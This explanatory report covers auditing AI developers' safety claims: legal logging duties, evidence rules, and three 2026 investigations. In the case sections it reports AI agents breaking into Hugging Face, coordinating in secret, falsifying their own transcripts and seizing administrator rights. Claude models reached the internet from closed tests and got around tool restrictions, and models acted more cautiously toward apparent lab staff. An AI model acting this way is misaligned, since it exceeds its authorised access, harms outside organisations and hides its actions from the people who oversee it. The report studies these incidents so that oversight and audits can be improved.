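A company that gives auditors access to its weights creates more ways for someone to steal them. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry trade secrets from one to another. Privacy law and export controls can restrict what a company may share, especially with foreign auditors.

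Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and use *clean teams*, people who may read the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest. AI companies can likewise have auditors work on site with monitored computers, and divide sensitive material among them so that no auditor sees all of it. Some tests can run in an enclave. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

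Researchers are also looking for evidence that doesn't require unrestricted access to weights. At a May 2026 workshop, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to produce it, including confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and rerunning computations. FAR.AI, one of the hosts, describes the workshop in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

Special access can affect the evidence an auditor collects. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce found that models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company staff. An auditor should therefore repeat some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

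Cost is a further objection. If audits are voluntary, careful developers pay for them and careless ones don't, and a small company might abandon a product because it can't afford even AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues reply that the level should match the risk, and that audits work best when all the leading developers have them. They also note that an audit firm may refuse the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. They recommend limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as at least the auditor or the developer remains responsible for harm.

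The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialist organisations that assess the safety of the most capable AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Chiodo wants audit teams to include an expert for every role on the development team, which would worsen the shortage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from several organisations and academic researchers could train for part-time audit work.

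Auditors also save labour by having AI systems read the records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on API credits to analyse the evidence from the OpenAI incident, and still had doubts about its AI readers' findings. METR also had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. This suggests that OpenAI's own models did much of the reading, which would mean a low grade for shared components. In such a case, the auditor should have another vendor's model reread a random sample of the transcripts, and have a person check the original passages behind each important finding.

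## Obtaining the records: legal duties, retention and use in court

Even an independent auditor can't examine a log that the builder never wrote or has deleted. Several laws now require AI companies to create or keep records, but most of them give access to public authorities, not to customers or the auditors they hire.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. Others belong to regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The invoicing agent probably wouldn't qualify, so its client would have to rely on a contract.

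The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system in its work. Either can be the builder whose claim an auditor checks.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the deployer need to monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

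For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which fields the log must contain, who writes it, how to protect it, or whether anyone must keep a second record. Suppose an employer claims that a recruiter reads every application before the hiring software's rejection goes out. Article 12 doesn't specifically require a record of whether the recruiter opened the application, so a log could comply and still not let an auditor determine whether the claim is true.

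Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for the risks of AI agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and the logs may be spread across them too. If a cloud company holds part of a log that neither the provider nor the deployer controls, neither article requires anyone to keep that part.

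Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an audit. If the hiring software rejects someone on 1 March 2028 and an auditor arrives in October, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market or in service by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without an Article 12 log. An auditor should ask when the system first went on sale and what has changed since.

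### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards may fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The European prEN 18229-1 builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European one relates it to the AI Act.

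Neither standard was final in September 2026, when Zhao found the international one at the final-draft stage and the European one listed as "Under Approval". CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, had adopted special measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. But iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

After the standard is published, the European Commission must still check that it accurately reflects the Act and then submit a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities will presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers only after these steps. If the standard's publication slips to the end of May 2027, the Commission will have about six months to complete them before the first logging duties begin.

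The contents page of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of the European standard, has headings for storage, retention and log protection, but none for a record kept by a second writer. The text under those headings could still require one. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists the instructions for use among the topics covered, so an auditor should request them early to find out which logs exist.

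### Who may demand the logs in Europe

Article 21, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to give a competent authority access to the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Article 74* (2026) also gives authorities full access to documentation and to training and testing data, as far as they need it. Authorities can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

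The July amendment gave much of this work to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the office now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also inspect remotely, which matters when a developer's main offices are outside the EU.

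The office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. A formal decision requires an answer, and the company can face daily penalties if it doesn't comply.

The most useful power for an audit may be the order to retain "all data and documents" that the office considers necessary. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but the minimum period for keeping logs is only a tenth of that. Without an early retention order, the evidence could be deleted long before the five years end.

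A rejected job applicant, or an auditor working for one, can't demand the log under Article 21. The applicant can complain to an authority, and should do so well within six months. The authority may then request the log. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk systems contributed to. The deployer writes that explanation, so an auditor can use it as a lead but not as an independent record.

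Only some systems must be checked independently. Providers assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses, while certain biometric systems and regulated products need an outside assessor called a *notified body*. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission now assigns this work to a notified body, but the provider still pays it directly. This is better than letting the provider choose, though the direct payment keeps the arrangement below Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade for control. The amendment also allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to appoint independent auditors to help it monitor companies.

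### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two main US state laws on the most capable models concern how companies manage severe risks, not what individual agents did. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

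The law requires dated versions of the framework, which makes some governance claims easier to audit. It also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years, though the public has no right to see it.

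New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them less time to report safety incidents.

| Law | Main records | Who sees them | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Event logs, kept for at least six months | The companies that control them; authorities on request | Only for some systems |
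| SB 53 | Safety framework; reports on new models; incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The public sees redacted frameworks and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the rest | No |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; an office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives incident reports | No |

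SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators were involved. These disclosures can show that a company used an evaluator, but the law doesn't specify how much access or independence the evaluator must have. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the weaknesses of both laws alongside the AI Assurance Levels. Neither law requires an audit even at the lowest of those levels.

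### Police reports and the missing first draft

California's SB 524 covers a much narrower subject but is more specific about evidence. Some police forces use software that drafts an officer's report from body camera audio. The officer edits and signs the report, and prosecutors and judges may later rely on it.

Suppose an AI-drafted police report states that a suspect shouted a threat, but the recording is unclear. The officer may have heard the threat, or the software may have invented it and the officer may have missed the error. Without the first draft, someone reading the signed report can't tell which happened. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One, a widely used product from the police supplier Axon, didn't save its original drafts.

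Under SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, a police report written partly or wholly with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police agency must keep the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio the draft was based on. Under the law, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

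A defence lawyer who obtains these records can compare the recording with the draft, then the draft with the signed report. If the threat appears in the draft but not in the recording, the software probably introduced it. If it appears only in the signed report, the officer added it, perhaps from memory. The comparison can't show how carefully the officer read the draft. The agency holds all these records, and the law doesn't require it to deposit a hash of the draft with anyone else.

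Other builders could adopt the same arrangement for incident reports, medical notes or audit findings written with AI. Saving the draft takes little extra work because the software has already produced it.

### Getting a machine's record into court

A party that offers a record in a US federal court must first show that the record is what the party claims it is. Since 2017, two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let the party do this with a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers a record made by an electronic system that produces accurate results. A qualified person certifies how the system works, for example that a mail gateway logs every delivery automatically.

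Rule 902(14) covers copied data. The usual method is to hash the original and the copy and certify that the hashes match. An auditor who copies a gateway log should therefore record its hash, the time, the equipment and the name of the person who made the copy. The party offering the copy must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

The certificate establishes only that the record is authentic, and a perfect copy of one of the falsified aider logs would still be false.

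The next obstacle is *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. One of the many exceptions admits records that a business made routinely at the time, unless the opponent shows that their source or the method of making them is untrustworthy. An auditor's finding that a harness drops some tool calls could support such a challenge. A company's own statements aren't hearsay when its opponent offers them, and these usually include what employees say about their work. If an engineer admits that the approval step was off for a week, the client can therefore use that admission in court.

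The federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by a person. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically weren't hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. Dai and colleagues call a harness's log hearsay, but a court following this reasoning might decide that the log's automatic entries are not. The same argument could even apply to an agent's message "all tests passed", which resembles testimony far more than a map marker does, even though nobody can cross-examine the agent. Parties can still object that such evidence is unreliable or misleading.

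Proposed Rule 707 would address part of this problem. It would apply to machine output offered without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Before admitting the output, the court would have to find that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Suppose a builder offers an AI model's conclusion that none of 1,300 transcripts contains a faked tool call. The builder would have to show that the model can detect faked calls, perhaps by testing it on planted examples. An ordinary log of deliveries would probably fall outside the rule, because it doesn't replace an expert's judgement.

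The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. Some critics feared it would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. The rule isn't in force and, under the normal timetable, couldn't take effect before 1 December 2027. State courts have their own rules of evidence.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also stop a company from deleting records. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, who wanted to look for ChatGPT answers that reproduced their articles.

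OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep deleted chats from hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from retaining their data. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the magistrate judge approved the next month. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

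The order came too late to save chats that OpenAI had already deleted, and it covered far more people than the case required. An agreement made in advance can avoid both problems by specifying which fields to keep, for which actions, and for how long. These limits also help companies comply with European data protection law, which forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary for its purpose. For example, the firm with the email policy P-7 could delete the text of its emails long before it deletes the grant and delivery logs.

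US companies have to preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even without a court order. But a federal court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A routine six-month deletion schedule would rarely show such intent, so a client who suspects a problem should send a written request to preserve the records at once.

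### What to secure by contract

Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss procurement as one way to get companies to accept audits. A buyer has the most influence before signing, and for an ordinary business agent the contract may be the auditor's only right of access. It should give the auditor:

- the records needed for each auditable claim, kept for the period under audit and long enough afterwards to finish the audit and resolve any dispute
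- written permission to collect records directly from the builder's cloud, mail, payment and model providers
- a halt to routine deletion within one working day of a written request that names the systems and dates concerned
- the first draft of any important report written with AI, its source material, and the name of the person who approved the final version
- a named employee who will certify how each logging system works and that the auditor's copies match the originals
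- every past version of the safety policies the builder relies on, unredacted where the law allows
- the same rights against subcontractors, and after the contract ends

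## How three checks went in 2026

Researchers investigated OpenAI in the summer of 2026 at its invitation, and OpenAI decided what they could see. They had no legal power or customer's contract. Anthropic ran two other large checks that year, both on its own records.

### Seven questions about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

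The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded the days after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure. The findings can therefore support claims about how the agents behaved, but not a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

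OpenAI held all the records. The researchers could request data and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. As a result, they couldn't use resampling, the method Anthropic used on its own incidents.

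Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

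### Three visits to get the data

The researchers started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. OpenAI added about 200 transcripts during the first visit and a much fuller copy of the board late on the last day. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were.

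On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full set would take much longer to assemble.

On the second visit, the researchers measured the gaps by drawing messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They traced only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Allowing for matches the search had missed, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

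OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It had selected the new ones with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers repeated their test with 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They matched six more to a likely author and couldn't match the last one. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board.

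This test works like Dai and colleagues' check for omissions, which compared a ledger with a harness's log. The researchers concluded that agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. One of the 100 sampled messages was untraced, which puts the 95% upper bound on the missing share at about 4.7%, so the sample supports "at least 95%" but not much more. Both records came from OpenAI, and the test can't reveal an agent missing from both.

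The larger set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them, and the researchers found two facts they had missed on the first visit. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was an agent that had assigned work to many others.

For the part of the agreed period before 6 July, the researchers saw only one transcript and no messages from the board, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had obtained administrator rights over the machines that ran the board. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but couldn't rule it out. If an outside party had held a hash of the board from 13 July,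 the researchers could have checked whether the board changed after that date.

### Reading millions of tokens with an unreliable reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so it could share blind spots with those agents.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check in the time they had. One reader left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't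 catch the model lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

These weaknesses make the finding about the agents' motives much less secure than the message counts, though it is still plausible. The counts come mostly from programs that counted entries on the board. The finding about motives comes largely from the AI readers, which classified 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and judged that about 60% of them mainly wanted to understand the scoring system. The researchers had no time to inspect these labels in detail. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote about their own reasons, which is the kind of evidence behind the claim about Claude's beliefs that Anthropic later withdrew.

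The researchers did test some of the AI-assisted work properly. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so a program estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the clock. To test the program, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and compared it with the program's estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. An auditor can test an AI reader the same way, by giving it passages for which a person has already established the answer.

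### What OpenAI could remove, and why METR agreed

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. They said the report noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

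The objection to these terms is that the company under investigation set the dates, selected the first transcripts, kept its own conduct out of scope and could remove evidence from the result. Chiodo criticised the redaction rights that Anthropic wanted to reserve, and the same criticism applies to OpenAI's.

Wijk and colleagues give two reasons for accommodating the company. METR's work depends on good relationships with developers, and it doesn't want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. The researchers knew that developers might not invite outsiders again after a harsh experience. They write that this concern affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

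This unusually frank admission confirms that a company can influence an auditor without paying a fee. A reader can't tell which passages would have been different. But OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in, and it twice invited the researchers back after they submitted drafts describing gaps in its data. The arrangement produced far better evidence than the two days originally planned would have. Its weakness is that OpenAI could have refused the second and third visits.

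### Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day it had found the three incidents described earlier. On 30 July it reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

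Anthropic held the transcripts, designed the search and judged the results. It used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent review. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. In July, Anthropic had said the earliest incidents were in April.

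Preparing records for METR's planned review therefore exposed an error before METR had examined anything, because Anthropic had to compare what it had searched with what existed. The figure 141,006 was an exact count of the runs Anthropic had searched, but readers could not tell from it whether those were all the relevant runs.

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, had already complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic hadn't fully answered questions about which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic announced a fourth incident a week later. Casar also objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances about safeguards while it withheld the logs.

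The letter also asked whether anyone had kept network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs would be a better starting point for a search than the transcripts, because connections to public addresses would show which test machines had reached the internet. An auditor could then check whether the set included each machine's transcripts. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests in which all four incidents happened, so its network records could have been a second source.

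### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These transcripts included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others at least as severe.

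Finding the four known incidents is a useful but small test of the search. A search that misses half of all such incidents still has a one in 16 chance of finding all four. The result is therefore weak evidence that the search missed nothing, even if the four were typical and nobody had adjusted the search to catch them.

Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage didn't flag wouldn't help much, because even if 300 sampled transcripts were all clean, up to about 4.7 million of the rest could contain incidents. When incidents are this rare, the auditor needs to plant disguised copies of known incidents among the transcripts instead and count how many the search finds.

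The search also couldn't show what had happened in tests whose records other organisations held. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident, not among the four, that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing. The institute had deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 to use the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

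The phrase "similar or worse severity" also did not rule out less severe cases. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds: Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four incidents. These cases don't contradict the September statement, but anyone who took it to mean that there were no other incidents would have been wrong. Anthropic also decided for itself which cases were severe enough to count.

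METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents gives it broader access than it had at OpenAI. The access includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026, so the claim that there were only four incidents of this severity still depends on Anthropic's own search.

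### One setting that stopped both blocking and logging

The third check concerned a safeguard that had left no record of its failure. Anthropic uses *blocking classifiers*, programs meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the classifiers hadn't worked on one kind of traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

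The traffic came from platforms where contractors talk to models and rate the answers to give Anthropic human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there without the classifiers blocking anything. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

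Someone who checked only the log of blocked or flagged conversations would have found no alerts from these platforms, and could not have told whether the safeguard was off or nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic could search the conversations afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. If the same setting had also stopped the storage of transcripts, that search would have been impossible.

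Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content.

| Group | Transcripts flagged as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
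| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The result is reassuring about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but less so about the red-teaming ones. If 30 random transcripts out of 378 contain no misuse, the 95% upper bound is still about 35 transcripts with misuse in the whole group. A malicious contractor would also have had the best cover in red-teaming, because asking for dangerous information was part of the job. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff should therefore have read all 378,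 which would have taken little extra effort.

The search also covered what people wrote but not what the models answered, so it could miss a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question. As with the 481 million transcripts, the result depends on how often the AI reader misses what it is looking for. An auditor could measure that by planting harmful requests written by experts.

The gap also led Anthropic to correct an earlier report. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, it had rated the risk from its models as very low. It now rates the risk during that period as low, and says the February report didn't account for the feedback platforms as a source of risk. An auditor who checked every statement in that report would have missed the problem unless they also asked for a list of all the ways people could reach the models.

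Anthropic didn't find a second problem on the same platforms through logs either. In April 2026 an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models beyond their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which had been exposed for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained that exposure within 90 minutes of learning about it. It concluded from the eleven-month gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

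### Outside reviews of other parts of the risk report

No outsider appears to have published a check of Anthropic's account of the feedback platforms. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi viewed Anthropic's report as moderately good news, assuming the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers of the report can't test that assumption.

Anthropic asked Claude to review the draft assessment of misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), and the report includes that review. According to The Next Web, a copy of Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes on the review, with access to internal messages, documents and code. It wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that would have been among the most informative. A model that reviews its own developer's assessment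 of its own family isn't independent, but its objection is a good lead, and an outside auditor should ask to see that incident first.

METR examined two other topics in the report under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

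METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR had extensive non-public data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

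An auditor with deeper access sees more confidential evidence that may need redacting, so a review with no redactions isn't necessarily more open. The redactions also didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see this disagreement, but they can't weigh all the evidence behind it.

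### Rules for the next investigation

| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Anthropic's search for incidents | Anthropic's review of feedback traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about agents' behaviour, 26 June to 13 July; safeguards and fixes excluded | 141,006 runs at first, then about 481 million transcripts | About 133 million exchanges over eleven months |
| Completeness | About 30% of relevant activity after two visits, a little over 90% after three | The first search missed a batch; the second found all four known incidents | Raw transcripts survived but alerts didn't; staff read 92 of 1,197 flagged transcripts |
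| Independence | Outside researchers without a fee, using OpenAI's records, credits and model | None yet; METR's findings are still to come | None; Anthropic's staff and model did the review |
| Right to publish | OpenAI could remove non-public information; the researchers could describe the general terms | Anthropic decided | Anthropic decided |

The three cases suggest some rules that an investigator can write into an agreement before starting:

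1. **Preserve the evidence at once.** The company copies all the relevant records on the day it discovers an incident, and lodges their hashes with an outside party. It also keeps a secured copy of the model that investigators can question.
2. **Let the investigators choose the records.** The company provides a list of every run in the period, and the investigators write the search that selects transcripts from it.
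3. **Measure completeness before writing the findings.** The investigators draw at least 100 events from a second record, such as a network log, and try to find each one in the transcripts. The agreement sets a minimum, perhaps 90%, and gives them the right to return until they reach it.
4. **Test every AI search with planted cases.** If the search finds all of 60 varied examples, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is about 5% for cases like those. The people who design the search shouldn't see the examples beforehand.
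5. **Use a reader from another developer**, and check its important findings by hand.
6. **Keep blocking and logging separate.** Each has its own switch, and a third system records every change to either one. A harmless test message that should trigger the safeguard goes through every route each day, so that a missing alert reveals a fault within a day instead of eleven months.
7. **Give "we found no others" a scope.** The statement names the dates, systems and kinds of test covered, and defines how severe an incident had to be to count.
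8. **Agree on publication first.** The agreement gives the investigators the publication and disclosure rights described earlier, and the company can't veto the report.
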